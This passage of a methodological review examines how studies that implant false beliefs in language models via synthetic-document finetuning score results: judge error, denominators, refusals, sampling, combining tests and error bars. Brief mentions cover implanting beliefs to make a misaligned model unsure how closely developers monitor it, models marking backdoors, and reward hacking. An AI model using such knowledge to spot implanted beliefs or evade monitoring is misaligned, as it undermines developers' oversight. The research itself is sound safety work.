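Out of 100 answers, 20 truly agree, and the judge correctly counts 18 of them as agreeing. It also wrongly counts 15% of the other 80, or 12 answers. So 12 of the 30 answers it counts as agreeing, or two fifths, are mistakes.

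With these error rates, a raw score is too high when the true rate is below 60% and too low when it is above. An unmodified model that truly agrees 5% of the time would score about 19%, and an SDF model that truly agrees 90% of the time would score about 83%. The judge's errors therefore make the difference between the two models look smaller than it is.

The formula assumes two labels. If "ambiguous" is added as a third, researchers need a table of how often the judge gives each label to each kind of answer, and have to invert that table as a matrix. They also need human graders who use "ambiguous" consistently, which may be harder.

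#### How many answers people have to grade

The two error rates are estimates, which makes the corrected score less certain. In simulations with 1,000 judged answers and 200 human-graded ones, Lee and colleagues found that ordinary 95% confidence intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true value. Intervals that allowed for both sources of error contained it about 95% of the time.

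In the example above, suppose people graded 100 answers of each kind to estimate the judge's error rates. Even if the judge then graded unlimited further answers, the corrected rate of 0.20 would have a margin of error of about 0.08 either way. If the same people had instead graded 200 randomly chosen answers and calculated the rate directly from those grades, the margin would have been under 0.06. A judge of this quality therefore adds nothing if people have to grade that many answers anyway and only a single rate is needed.

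Lee and colleagues calculate when a corrected judge can be more accurate than human grading with the same number of human labels. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85%. At 90%, the corrected judge is more accurate when the true rate is between roughly 17% and 83%. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. None was good enough, though the strongest came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

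Belief grading is probably closer to the easier benchmark, at least for direct questions. The judge is also more useful if one set of human labels can serve for many scores, such as those for all 24 facts, but that works only if the judge makes the same kinds of mistake across all of them.

### Errors that differ between arms

If the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity in every arm, its errors shrink the differences between arms but don't change how the arms rank, except by chance. With the values above, every true difference shrinks to three quarters of its size.

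Judge errors are a worse problem when their rates differ between the models being compared. In the following example, which uses invented figures, the prompted model truly agrees with the implanted fact more often than the SDF model. But the judge detects agreement more reliably in the SDF model's answers, perhaps because they follow the universe context more closely. The judge's specificity is 0.85 for both models.

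| | Prompted model | SDF model |
|---|---|---|
| True belief rate | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Raw score if sensitivity is 0.90 for both | 0.60 | 0.525 |
| Raw score if sensitivity is 0.75 and 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| The unequal scores, corrected with the average sensitivity of 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| The unequal scores, corrected with each model's own sensitivity | 0.60 | 0.50 |

With unequal error rates, the SDF model appears to be ahead although it is actually behind. Correcting both scores with the average error rates slightly enlarges this false lead, because it divides the difference by 0.70. Only correcting each arm with its own error rates recovers the true scores.

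Fiedler found a real case of this, in which two language models answered biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 was more accurate than Qwen 2.5 by 0.048, but when a third model, Mistral Large, judged the answers, Gemma appeared to be less accurate by 0.127. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates increased Gemma's apparent deficit to 0.330, with a confidence interval that excluded zero, so the wrong result looked statistically solid.

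The judge graded Gemma's answers much less accurately than Qwen's. Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's, where 0 means that the labels carry no information. The correction divides by J, so a small J magnifies every error. Using the judge's separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty but produced an interval from −0.635 to +0.528, which is too wide to be useful.

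This qualifies one of Lee and colleagues' arguments for the correction. They point out that it still works when the human-graded answers have a different true rate from the answers being scored, provided that the judge's error rates stay the same. Belief experiments need this property because the unmodified model may almost never agree with a claim that the SDF model nearly always repeats. But the judge's error rates are also likely to differ between the arms, because their answers are so different. Human labels from one arm are therefore a poor basis for correcting the scores of another.

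Fiedler had more success with a method called PPI++. It starts with an estimate from the human labels for each model and uses the judge only to adjust that estimate, by comparing the judge's average on the human-graded answers with its average on all the others. It gives a less informative judge less weight, so a useless judge barely changes the human estimate. On the biology questions, the method correctly found Gemma ahead but put its lead at 0.149, about three times too high. The method also requires the human-graded answers to be a fair sample from the same arm.

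Comparing the judge's J in the two arms gives some warning that a shared correction may mislead, but Fiedler found that this check can miss the problem. On mathematics questions, the two models were practically tied and the judge's J did not differ clearly between them, yet the shared correction put Gemma significantly behind. Small differences between arms are therefore unreliable even when the judge seems equally good at grading both.

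Judge error is much less likely to account for large differences in scores than small ones. If two arms had the same true belief rate, a 46-point gap between their scores could arise only if at least one of the judge's error rates differed by 46 points or more between them, which anyone reading a few dozen transcripts would notice. No plausible judge error explains the gap between 0.6% and 47% in Sutradhar and Roger's push-back test, or the large drop in prompted models' scores under scrutiny. Judge error could more easily explain the further 8 points that training against mentions of the tag added in the push-back test, or small differences between variants of SDF.

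### Grading without a judge, or with more than one

Two-option questions need no judge, because researchers can take the score from the probabilities the model gives to the two options. These probabilities also distinguish a model that gives the false answer 0.55 from one that gives it 0.99. Models can favor one answer letter, so each question should appear with the options in both orders.

Slocum and colleagues found that the two-option and open-ended questions gave similar results across their experimental arms. This is indirect evidence that the Open-Ended judge works reasonably well, since the two-option scores do not depend on it. There is no such evidence for the causal and Fermi judges, because their tests have no two-option counterpart. Two-option questions also can't measure whether a model would have used the false answer unprompted, because they show it the true one.

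String matching is too crude to replace a judge but could help audit one. An answer that uses only one name for the Kansas amendment, either the invented "Value the Unborn" or the real "Value Them Both", almost certainly follows the corresponding account. A short script could compare the names with the judge's labels over thousands of answers, separately for each arm, and flag mismatches for a person to read.

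Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes, but in Fiedler's biology case two judges from different companies picked the same wrong winner. Mistral Large put Gemma 3 behind by 0.127, and Gemma 4, the second judge, put it behind by 0.115. Simple self-preference doesn't explain this result well, since Gemma 4 underrated a model from its own family. Agreement between judges is weak evidence that they are right, but their disagreements are useful for choosing which answers people should check.

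Truth probes don't need a judge because they use the model's activations instead of its written answers. They also make errors, as they did on conversations in the unmodified model, and these are harder to measure than a judge's. A person can check a judge's label by reading the answer, but can't tell what the model believes by looking at its activations. Researchers can therefore test a probe only on statements where they are already confident of the model's view, and they lack that confidence about implanted facts.

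## How do graded answers become a belief rate?

After the judge has labelled every answer, researchers turn the labels into a percentage. Several reasonable ways of doing this can give very different scores for the same answers.

### Two definitions

Suppose the judge decides that F answers agree with the implanted fact, that T answers agree with the reference fact, and that the rest are ambiguous. Slocum and colleagues leave out the ambiguous answers, so their belief rate is

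belief rate = F / (F + T)

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) also discards ambiguous answers to its open-ended questions. It implants five false facts, including the oven temperature and the Kansas referendum.

Sutradhar and Roger divide by everything they asked:

belief rate = U / N

N is the number of fact-question pairs, and U is the number of answers that agree with the implanted fact without naming the prompt as their source. An ambiguous answer adds to N but not to U, so it lowers the belief rate. Every arm used the same 25 facts, with eight downstream tasks, six questions about causal implications and eight Fermi estimates per fact. N is therefore 150 for causal implications and 200 for each of the other two tests.

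For the same set of labels, U / N is never higher than F / (F + T), because U is at most F and N is at least F + T. A lower score in Sutradhar and Roger's paper therefore doesn't by itself mean that the belief is shallower.

### Answers that take neither side

In an invented example, a model gives 20 answers. Six state the false fact, four state the true one and ten mention neither. None of them names a prompt.

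| Treatment of the ten silent answers | Belief rate | Share agreeing with the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Discard them | 6 / 10 = 60% | 4 / 10 = 40% |
| Count them as agreeing with the truth | 6 / 20 = 30% | 14 / 20 = 70% |
| Keep them as a separate group | 6 / 20 = 30% | 4 / 20 = 20% |

Counting silence as truth gives the same belief rate as counting it separately, but it makes the model appear to state the truth much more often than it does.

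To find out which version a model favours when it commits itself, 60% is the better figure. It doesn't penalise a model for leaving the oven temperature out of an answer that had no need of it. To predict how often the false claim will turn up in the model's work, 30% is better. The two are related by a simple formula:

share of all answers = share of counted answers × proportion of answers counted

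In the example, this is 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30. Anyone who knows what proportion of answers the researchers discarded can convert one rate into the other.

Discarding answers can also change which model has the higher belief rate. Suppose a second model also gives 20 answers, of which ten state the false fact, eight state the true one and two mention neither. It stated the false fact in four more answers than the first model did, but its belief rate among counted answers is 10 / 18, or 56%, lower than the first model's 60%.

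Slocum and colleagues' causal judge counts silence as agreement with the truth, which means few causal answers are excluded. The causal score is therefore close to a share of all answers, while the Fermi score is a share of only the answers that took a side.

Readers can easily miss when a belief rate leaves out ambiguous responses. In the caption to the Fermi results in their paper's online summary, Slocum and colleagues describe each bar as a proportion of responses, without mentioning that they skipped the ambiguous ones.

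#### When vagueness is a sign of doubt

Leaving out ambiguous answers does little harm if they are unrelated to belief, but in a debate they are often related to it. For example, the prompted model's last reply about Kansas abandoned the false story without stating the true result.

Slocum and colleagues discard ambiguous answers in debates too, so a reply like this is not counted in the score. Suppose a prompted model keeps the claim in four debates out of ten, concedes the truth in two and gives ambiguous answers in four. Its belief rate is 4 / 6, or 67%, although it kept the claim in only 40% of the debates. If SDF models give ambiguous answers less often, their true lead over prompted models in debates is larger than the reported one.

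One way to deal with this uncertainty is to report a range. In the example of 20 answers, the belief rate would be 30% if none of the silent answers came from belief in the implanted fact, and 80% if all of them did. A range that wide would at least show readers that the test left half of the answers unexplained.

### Answers that name the prompt

Sutradhar and Roger's rule against naming the prompt has a large effect. When they put a false fact in the tag, the original Qwen3-8B acted on it in 30% of answers, but did so without naming the prompt in only 8%. After training on 40 other facts with 500 documents each, these rates rose to 57% and 32%. Training therefore nearly doubled the overall rate, but quadrupled the rate that excludes answers naming the prompt.

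Another option is to take only the answers that act on the fact and calculate the share that don't mention the prompt. This gives about 27% for the original model and 56% for the trained one. Sutradhar and Roger avoid this rate because each arm would have its own denominator. A model that acted on the fact in only one of 100 answers, and didn't mention the prompt in that answer, would score 100%.

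One of their failed training runs shows that a single figure can be misleading. The reward gave some credit even to answers that referred to the prompt indirectly. After training, the model acted on the fact 95% of the time, but on direct questions about new facts, 78% to 93% of the answers that acted on the fact also cited the prompt. If both figures applied to the same questions, the belief rate under the team's definition would be about 7% to 21%.

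Even within their paper, they don't use "belief rate" quite consistently. For Qwen3.6-27B, they use it for the figure of about 0.9 that includes answers naming the prompt.

The rule affects only arms with the fact in the prompt, since an ordinary SDF model has no such text to cite. It probably explains part of an apparent conflict between the two papers. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, prompted models did about as well as SDF models on the tests of generality. In Sutradhar and Roger's experiments, the original model with the fact in its prompt scored almost zero on similar tests, because when it went along with the fact, it nearly always said where the fact came from. The experiments also differed in model size and in how persuasive the prompt was.

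### Refusals

A model may also decline to answer, which is common for AKC facts because it can reasonably reply that the event happened after its training data ends. On open-ended questions about these facts, Slocum and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model declined about 20% of the time and the unmodified model about 50%. They reported scores only for the questions that each model answered.

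These percentages are probably rough. Wang and colleagues gave the same two figures six months earlier, for different experiments and for events both before and after the knowledge cutoff. The later paper may have reused them instead of counting again.

To see what the refusals do to a comparison, suppose each model gets 100 questions. The numbers of agreeing answers here are invented.

| | Unmodified | Fine-tuned | Difference |
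|---|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 50 | 80 | 30 |
| Answers that agree with the implanted fact | 40 | 76 | 36 |
| Share of answered questions | 80% | 95% | 15 points |
| Share of all questions | 40% | 76% | 36 points |

The 15-point gap measures how training changed the version of events that the model gives when it gives one, while the 36-point gap measures how much more often a user who asks about the event will hear the false version. Most of the larger gap arises because the fine-tuned model answers more often, which is also an effect of the training. A safety tester who needs a model to act on a false event would want to know about that effect.

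Refusals also inflate the unmodified model's high starting score on AKC facts. If it refused to answer half of the open-ended questions, its agreement rate across all of them was half the reported score.

The two models may also have answered different questions. The unmodified model may decline questions that mention a date after its cutoff but answer more general ones. In that case, the 50 questions it answers are a different mix from the 80 that the fine-tuned model answers. Comparing the models only on questions that both answered would fix this, but it would leave out the questions that only the fine-tuned model answered, where training may have made the most difference.

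Refusals also can't be counted as agreement with the truth. A refusal to discuss Syria in December 2024 doesn't show that the model believes Assad fell. Because we don't know what the models would have answered, we can again say only that agreement is between 40% and 90% for the unmodified model and between 76% and 96% for the fine-tuned model.

### Keeping a claim for several turns

In Sutradhar and Roger's push-back test, the user asks the model what it knows about a claim and whether the claim is accurate, then gives two rebuttals. They count the claim as held only if the model asserts it in its first answer and still asserts it after both rebuttals. They divide the number of conversations that meet this standard by the number of all attempts, which is 200 in the main test (eight conversations about each of 25 facts).

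In one conversation that passed, a tag dated Netflix's founding to 1998 (it was 1997). The model called the statement accurate and repeated this after each rebuttal, adding that reputable sources confirmed it. If it had rejected the date at the start, the attempt would have failed before the user pushed back.

The score therefore combines two things:

share held = share asserted at first × share of those that survive the rebuttals

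The following example uses invented figures for 100 conversations with each of two models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Asserts the claim at first | 90 | 50 |
| Still asserts it after both rebuttals | 45 | 40 |
| Held, out of all conversations | 45% | 40% |
| Held, out of those where it asserted the claim at first | 50% | 80% |

Model A is more likely to be asserting the claim at the end of a conversation, but Model B is much harder to talk out of it. Dividing by all attempts suits a researcher who needs a method that works from start to finish. The 50% and 80% figures suit someone studying resistance to argument, but they have a weakness, because Model B may assert only the claims it finds most plausible, which would be easier to defend.

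This matters for the original model's score of 0.6%, or two of 320 conversations, in a version of the test with 80 facts and four conversations about each. The score alone doesn't show whether the model kept giving in to the user or had rejected nearly all of the claims from the start. The opening question gives the model a chance to judge the claim's accuracy, so early rejection seems likely. In that case, the gap between 0.6% and the trained models' 47% to 55% comes partly from what the models said before anyone challenged them.

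Slocum and colleagues apply a similarly strict rule to their truth probe, which passes only if it classifies the false answer as true and the true answer as false. A probe guessing at random would pass 25% of the time, compared with 50% if only one of the two classifications counted. A score of 40% is therefore above chance on this test, though it would be below chance on a two-option question.

### Samples, temperature and reasoning

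#### How many answers

More answers make a belief rate more precise, but adding facts usually helps more than asking about the same ones again. If 200 answers were independent and half agreed with the implanted facts, the margin of error would be about 7 points either way. But if the answers come from eight conversations about each of 25 facts, they are not independent. If a model always held some of those facts and never held the others, the 200 conversations would be no more informative than 25, one per fact, and the margin would be about 20 points. Real cases fall somewhere between the two.

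If researchers count a fact as believed when the model holds it in at least one conversation, the belief rate rises with the number of conversations. Suppose a model holds each fact in 20% of conversations. The belief rate would be about 59% with four conversations per fact and 83% with eight, even though the model is the same. Averaging over all conversations gives 20% in both cases, apart from chance variation.

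#### Temperature

The temperature setting controls how randomly a model chooses each word. At temperature 1, the model picks words according to the probabilities it computes, while at temperature 0 it always picks the most likely word.

Suppose a model's answer to each of ten questions depends on a single word. It gives the false word a probability of 60% on seven questions and 10% on the other three. At temperature 1, it will give the false answer 45% of the time on average. At temperature 0, it will always give the false answer to the first seven questions and never to the other three, so its score is 70%. Longer answers are more complicated, because an early word can change everything that follows. But a low temperature generally hides how close the model came to answering differently, and asking the same question again at temperature 0 adds almost no information.

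Sutradhar and Roger measured all their belief rates at temperature 1. Another study's scores could differ from theirs just because it used temperature 0.

#### Visible reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Sutradhar and Roger left this on and gave their judge both the reasoning and the answer. For example, an answer fails if it states a date as the model's own knowledge after the reasoning attributed that date to "the provided facts", even though a judge given only the final answer would pass it.

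A model that reasons less has fewer opportunities to mention the prompt. In one of the team's failed attempts to train a model not to mention its tag, the model stopped reasoning almost entirely and its belief rate reached 1.0. The lack of reasoning probably explains that score more than any deeper belief does. The amount of reasoning can also vary between models in the same study. In the published examples, Qwen reasons in its usual way, while the prompts for Llama and OLMo ask for step-by-step reasoning before the final answer. Llama and OLMo's reasoning often reads like a finished article and says less than Qwen's about what the user is asking, so it may be less likely to reveal where a fact came from.

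More reasoning could also lower a score by helping a model notice that a claim is false. Slocum and colleagues tested this on SDF versions of Qwen3-32B, using six facts. They asked for up to 30 steps of thought, told the model to think aloud for between five seconds and a full working day, or forced it to use a fixed number of tokens. No method consistently reduced belief. Within a single chain of reasoning, the models switched between the true and false claims in at most 10% of cases, usually to the true claim for egregious facts and to the false claim for more plausible ones.

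The team stopped at 1,200 tokens of reasoning because beyond that the model just repeated itself until it reached the length limit. A response with no final answer differs from a refusal and from a considered statement that both versions are possible. If researchers discard such responses, a model that often gets stuck can still have a high belief rate.

Turning reasoning off may affect scores more than lengthening it. The Qwen 3 models that sometimes scored well below Llama had reasoning turned off, but they also differ from Llama in other ways.

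### What makes a belief rate comparable

The most useful thing a study can publish is the number of answers with each label, separately for every arm and test. Suppose a prompted model gets 200 questions. It agrees with the implanted fact in 90 answers, 20 of which name the prompt. It agrees with the reference fact in 40, gives 50 ambiguous answers and declines to answer 20 times. A reader can work out any of the rates from these counts.

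| What is counted | Belief rate |
|---|---|
| Answers that agree with either fact | 90 / 130 = 69% |
| All questions the model answered | 90 / 180 = 50% |
| All questions | 90 / 200 = 45% |
| All questions, without answers that name the prompt | 70 / 200 = 35% |

A study that reports only the 69% should at least state the denominator and how many answers it left out in each arm. An average over all arms is not enough, because the unmodified model may refuse or give no answer far more often than the others.

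The judge should label silent answers separately. If it counts them as agreeing with the truth, as in the causal test, readers can't separate them using the published counts, and someone would have to regrade the answers. Unfinished answers should have their own count for the same reason. For conversations with several turns, the study should report how many claims the model asserted at first and how many it still asserted at the end. It should also take a sentence to report the temperature, the number of samples per question and whether the judge saw the model's reasoning, because readers can't work these out from the counts.

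## How should scores from several tests and facts be combined?

The main experiment of Slocum and colleagues has four arms, 24 facts and three tests of generality, which give 288 belief rates, not counting challenge tests or probes. To decide which method implants facts more deeply, researchers have to combine such rates, and how they combine them can determine which method ranks first.

### What published studies report

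Slocum and colleagues do not calculate an overall score for belief depth, and instead chart generality, robustness and internal representation separately, broken down by fact category. Wang and colleagues also plotted their question-based tests side by side and reported the probe results separately. They write that "overall belief" stayed roughly constant across three Claude models of increasing capability, but this is a verbal summary of several curves, without a formula.

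Later studies, including Sutradhar and Roger's, have mostly followed the same practice. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) is about implanted beliefs on reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). It groups eleven tests under four headings: direct questions, generality, robustness and the model's opinion of its own reward hacking.

Slocum and colleagues made an exception when they studied salience in a small Qwen model. They pooled Open-Ended Belief, MCQ Distinguish and Context Comparison into one score to compare belief with salience as they varied the training data. They don't say how they combined the three, but they probably took a simple average.

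All three of those tests use direct questions about the fact, so the pooled score gives little information about generality, which less varied documents harm most. The three tests also respond differently to more training. For the more plausible facts, scores on the first two were already high after 10,000 documents, while Context Comparison scores kept rising. A pooled score can therefore rise because of only one test.

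### Rules for combining tests

Suppose method A scores 0.90 on generality, 0.90 on a truth probe and 0.10 on robustness, while method B scores 0.65, 0.65 and 0.60. These scores are invented, but a persuasive prompt produces a pattern much like method A's.

| Rule | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Geometric mean | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Aspects scoring at least 0.50 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
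| Aspects scoring at least 0.70 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Averaging the scores treats belief as a collection of tendencies in which more of one makes up for less of another, so ten points of robustness count as much as ten points of generality. Under that definition of belief, the two methods are equally good.

If the combined score is the minimum across aspects, a belief counts as deep only when it scores well on every aspect. Slocum and colleagues reason in roughly this way when they call prompted beliefs shallow despite their good scores on generality. Averaging the scores would have made those beliefs look considerably deeper.

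The geometric mean is a compromise that multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root, so doubling one score makes up for halving another. But a single score of zero makes the index zero. Counting passes is easy to understand, but the winner can depend on the pass mark, as the last two rows of the table show.

Taking the minimum also biases the combined score downward. If three tests each have a true score of 0.60 and independent random errors of about 0.08, the lowest measured score will average about 0.53. With eight such tests, it will average about 0.49. A study that uses more tests will therefore tend to report shallower beliefs, even if the models are identical.

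The final score can also depend on whether one combines tests or facts first. Suppose a model scores 0.90 on generality and 0.10 on robustness for one fact, and the reverse for another. Averaging over facts first gives 0.50 on both tests, so the minimum is 0.50. Taking each fact's minimum across the two tests first gives 0.10 for both facts, so the average is 0.10. The second order is better for judging whether the model holds any single fact deeply.

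All these rules assume that a score of 0.60 means about the same thing on every test, which is rarely true. Random guessing scores 25% on the truth probe but 50% on a two-option question. Normalised gains would make the scores somewhat more comparable, but a debate and a recipe would still differ in difficulty.

### The case for a profile

A profile lists the score for each aspect. It is useful mainly because different uses require different things from a belief. Wang and colleagues' false claim about code comments scored near zero on Context Comparison, so the model recognised the claim as false when it considered it. Taking the minimum score would therefore have classed the implant as a failure, even though the model still used the comments to mark its backdoors, which was all the researchers needed.

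An implanted belief needs to be more robust in an agent that works for hours than in a short coding task. But Wang and colleagues point out that it may be enough to make a misaligned model less certain about how closely its developers monitor it. A score of 0.50 might be enough for that purpose.

A profile also shows where tests disagree, which can be the most informative part of the results. When Wang and colleagues put the true universe context in an SDF model's system prompt, the model switched to the true answer on MCQ Distinguish, but its scores on Open-Ended Belief and Context Comparison fell much less. An average would show a moderate drop, which describes none of the three tests well. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* warns that SDF beliefs remain open to doubts about role-play and context. If a belief changes with the context, an average depends heavily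 on which contexts the researchers tested.

Sometimes a single number is unavoidable, for example when choosing among fifty training recipes. It is best to base the rule for combining scores on the intended use, fix it before seeing the results, and publish the separate scores as well. A team that chooses the rule after seeing the results can try several and keep the one that favours its method.

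### Tests that share questions or a judge

Slocum and colleagues used the same open-ended questions and the same judge for ordinary questioning, the instruction to scrutinise beliefs, the critique and the debate, so high scores on all four are not independent confirmations of a belief. If a question's wording steers models towards the implanted fact, or the judge misclassifies a certain kind of answer, all four scores can be wrong in the same direction.

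Averaging scores reduces random error less when their errors are correlated. If four scores each have a standard error of 0.08 (the typical size of their random error), their average has a standard error of 0.04 when the errors are unrelated. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.6, the standard error of the average is 0.067, so using four tests instead of one reduces it by only about a sixth.

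The truth probe uses no judge, but its score is not fully independent of the MCQ Distinguish score. The probe's statements come from the MCQ Distinguish questions, so a badly written pair of options can affect both scores. Nearly everything depends on the universe contexts, which supply the facts for the documents, the questions and the judge's instructions.

Shared questions also increase the weight of whatever they measure. If *Shallow Beliefs*' eleven tests went into a plain average, its four tests of direct questioning would make up 36% of the score and its two tests of generality only 18%. Averaging within each heading first would give each heading 25%. Equal weights are still a choice about what matters, but they don't depend on how many tests each heading contains.

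Shared questions are an advantage, however, when measuring how far scores drop under scrutiny. The scrutiny test repeats the ordinary open-ended questions, so a question that is unusually easy to answer with the implanted fact raises both scores, and subtracting one from the other cancels much of that effect. This makes the drop easier to interpret than the average of the two scores.

### Weighting facts and categories

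An average over facts also weights each category by the number of facts in it, even if nobody chose those weights. Nine of Slocum and colleagues' 24 facts are egregious, and each of the other three categories has five. For their experiments on longer reasoning and model size, they used a subset of six facts, two each from the egregious, subtle and BKC categories. The next table shows how two more invented methods would score on these sets.

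| | Method C | Method D |
|---|---|---|
| Score on each egregious fact | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Score on every other fact | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Average over the 24 facts | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Average over the four categories | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Average over the six-fact subset | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Method D wins if every fact counts equally, method C wins if every category counts equally, and they tie on the subset. The methods are the same in each case, but egregious facts get 37.5% of the weight in the average over facts, 25% in the average over categories, and a third in the subset.

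If the question is whether a method can replace what a model already knows, it is reasonable to leave out the AKC facts, which are weak evidence about this. Leaving them out would lower method C's score to 0.57 and method D's to 0.63.

The best weights depend on which facts people want to implant. A tester who needs a model to believe in a plausible recent event should give little weight to implausible facts, such as honeybees breaking the sound barrier, while someone testing the limits of a method should give them nearly all the weight. For a general comparison, equal weights for categories are easier to defend than weights that depend on how many facts of each kind a team wrote. But the categories are rough, so the scores for each category should appear next to any average.

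### What the error bars mean

The error bars in Slocum and colleagues' charts of generality show the standard deviation across facts, which is a measure of how much the scores vary from one fact to another. They don't show how precisely the study measured the average, which many readers expect from an error bar.

The standard error of the average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of facts. For example, if the standard deviation is 0.20 and there are 25 facts, the standard error is 0.04.

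| Facts | Standard deviation | Standard error | 95% margin either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 24 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

(The margins allow for the extra uncertainty of estimating a standard deviation from a few facts.)

The error bar would look the same in all three rows, although the average is three times as precise with 24 facts as with five. A reader who takes the bars for 95% margins will be slightly too confident about a category with five facts and much too cautious about the average over all 24. The standard deviation is still worth showing because it separates a method that scores 0.70 on every fact from one that scores 1.00 on some and 0.20 on others.

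#### Many questions about few facts

Counting answers instead of facts gives a smaller margin of error, but that margin is valid only if the answers are independent. With 40 questions about each of 24 facts, there are 960 answers. If they were independent and half agreed with the implanted facts, the standard error would be 0.016 and the 95% margin about 3 percentage points.

But answers about the same fact are not independent. The intra-fact correlation measures how closely they go together. It is 0 if knowing one answer reveals nothing about the other answers on that fact, and 1 if they are always the same. With m questions per fact and a correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent answers is

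effective answers = total answers / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With 40 questions per fact and a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 960 / 20.5, or about 47. The standard error rises to 0.073 and the margin of error to about 14 points.

Asking more questions about each fact would hardly help. Ten questions per fact would be worth about 44 independent answers, and an unlimited number would be worth only 48 independent answers. Spreading the same 960 questions over 48 facts, with 20 for each, would be worth about 91.

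*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for the clustered standard error that takes the correlation from the data, so nobody needs to know it in advance. For each pair of answers about the same fact, the formula multiplies the two answers' differences from the overall average and adds the product to the usual calculation. The product is positive when both answers are above the average or both are below it, so the standard error is larger when answers about a fact tend to fall on the same side of the average.

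Another approach is the cluster bootstrap. It draws 24 facts at random from the original 24, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score using all the answers about each fact drawn. It repeats this thousands of times and measures how much the scores vary. It is especially useful for a geometric mean or an average of minimums, which have no simple formula for the standard error. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes this method.

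Ignoring clusters is a common mistake. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small, so the correct ones would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large. The factor is 4.5 in the example with 960 answers, because that example has many questions about few facts.

The larger margin is the right one for claims about facts in general. For claims about only these 24 facts, the differences between facts are not a source of error, and the margin in the example shrinks to about 2 points. Researchers who compare ways of implanting beliefs nearly always want to make the general claim. Even the larger margin is probably too small for that, because they choose their facts by hand rather than at random from all possible falsehoods.

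### Comparing arms on the same facts

Some facts are easy for every method and others are hard for every method. Comparing the two arms' averages leaves this variation in as noise. A paired comparison removes much of it by first calculating the difference between the arms for each fact. Here is an invented example with five facts.

| Fact | SDF | Prompted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
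| 2 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.13 |

The standard deviation across facts is about 0.27 in each arm, so on a chart the error bars would overlap almost completely. Treating the arms as two unrelated sets of facts gives the difference of 0.13 a standard error of 0.17, and a 95% interval from −0.26 to 0.52. But SDF is ahead on every fact by a similar amount. The standard deviation of the five differences is only 0.057, so the paired standard error is

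0.057 / √5 = 0.025

and the interval runs from about 0.06 to 0.20. The data are the same, but only the paired analysis shows that SDF is ahead.

Both main studies have the data for a paired comparison, since each tested all its main arms on the same facts. Miller recommends publishing the differences between models along with their standard errors and the correlation between the models' scores. The correlation matters because pairing reduces the standard error only if the arms tend to score high on the same facts. If the unmodified model scores near zero on almost everything, pairing it with an SDF model gains little, but the difference between their scores is usually so large that this doesn't matter.

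With more than two arms, one can fit a single statistical model to all the scores. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes a model in which each score is the sum of an overall average, an effect of the arm, an effect of the cluster (here, the fact) and a random remainder. This version assumes that a difficult fact lowers every arm's score by the same amount. That is doubtful for implanted beliefs, because prompting may fail to implant an absurd claim while SDF still partly succeeds. Calculating the difference between arms for each fact avoids the assumption.

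#### Small categories and many comparisons

Pairing cannot make up for having very few facts. If a study with five facts in a category only counts which method scores higher on each, one of two equally good methods would win on all five by chance one time in 16. The usual threshold for significance is one in 20, so no result from a five-fact category could be significant on this test. A study needs a little over 30 facts to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points, if the differences vary between facts with a standard deviation of 20 points.

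A large set of charts is also likely to show some differences that arose by chance. Four arms make six pairs, so four categories and eight tests give 192 comparisons. If none of the arms really differed, about ten comparisons would pass the one-in-20 standard anyway. *evalci* includes Holm's correction, which sets a much stricter standard for the smallest p-value and relaxes it step by step for the rest. It applies the correction to all the comparisons, including those a researcher might leave out.

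The opposite mistake is to treat a nonsignificant difference as proof that two methods are equal. Prompted and SDF models did about equally well on the generality tests, but with so few facts per category, a 10-point difference could easily go unnoticed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses equivalence tests, in which researchers decide beforehand how small a difference must be to count as none. If they choose 5 points, they can call two methods equivalent only when the whole confidence interval for the difference lies between −5 and +5 points.

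### Repeated training runs

None of these calculations fully accounts for chance differences between training runs. Two models trained on the same documents can differ because training started from different random numbers or used the documents in a different order. Asking the same model more questions can't reveal this variation.

The problem is worse for some arms than for others. A lucky run of single-fact SDF affects only one of Sutradhar and Roger's 25 facts, so much of the luck averages out. For their prompt-conditioned model, one lucky run could raise the score on every fact. If luck shifts a model's scores by about 5 points, it would shift the average of the 25 single-fact models by about 1 point, but the prompt-conditioned model's average by the full 5. Pairing by fact does not remove this shift, because every difference would contain it.

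Their table of training settings lists only one random seed, the number that determines the program's random choices, so it is hard to know how much of a small gap would reappear if they trained the models again. An example is the 8-point gap between their two trained models on the push-back test. The gaps of 40 points or more between the trained models and the original are much more likely to reappear.

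Training each arm at least three times would give a rough idea of this variation. Researchers could also compare two runs of the same method as if they were different methods. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses a similar check, comparing two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. If two runs of SDF often differ by 8 points, an 8-point lead over another method is weak evidence that SDF works better.

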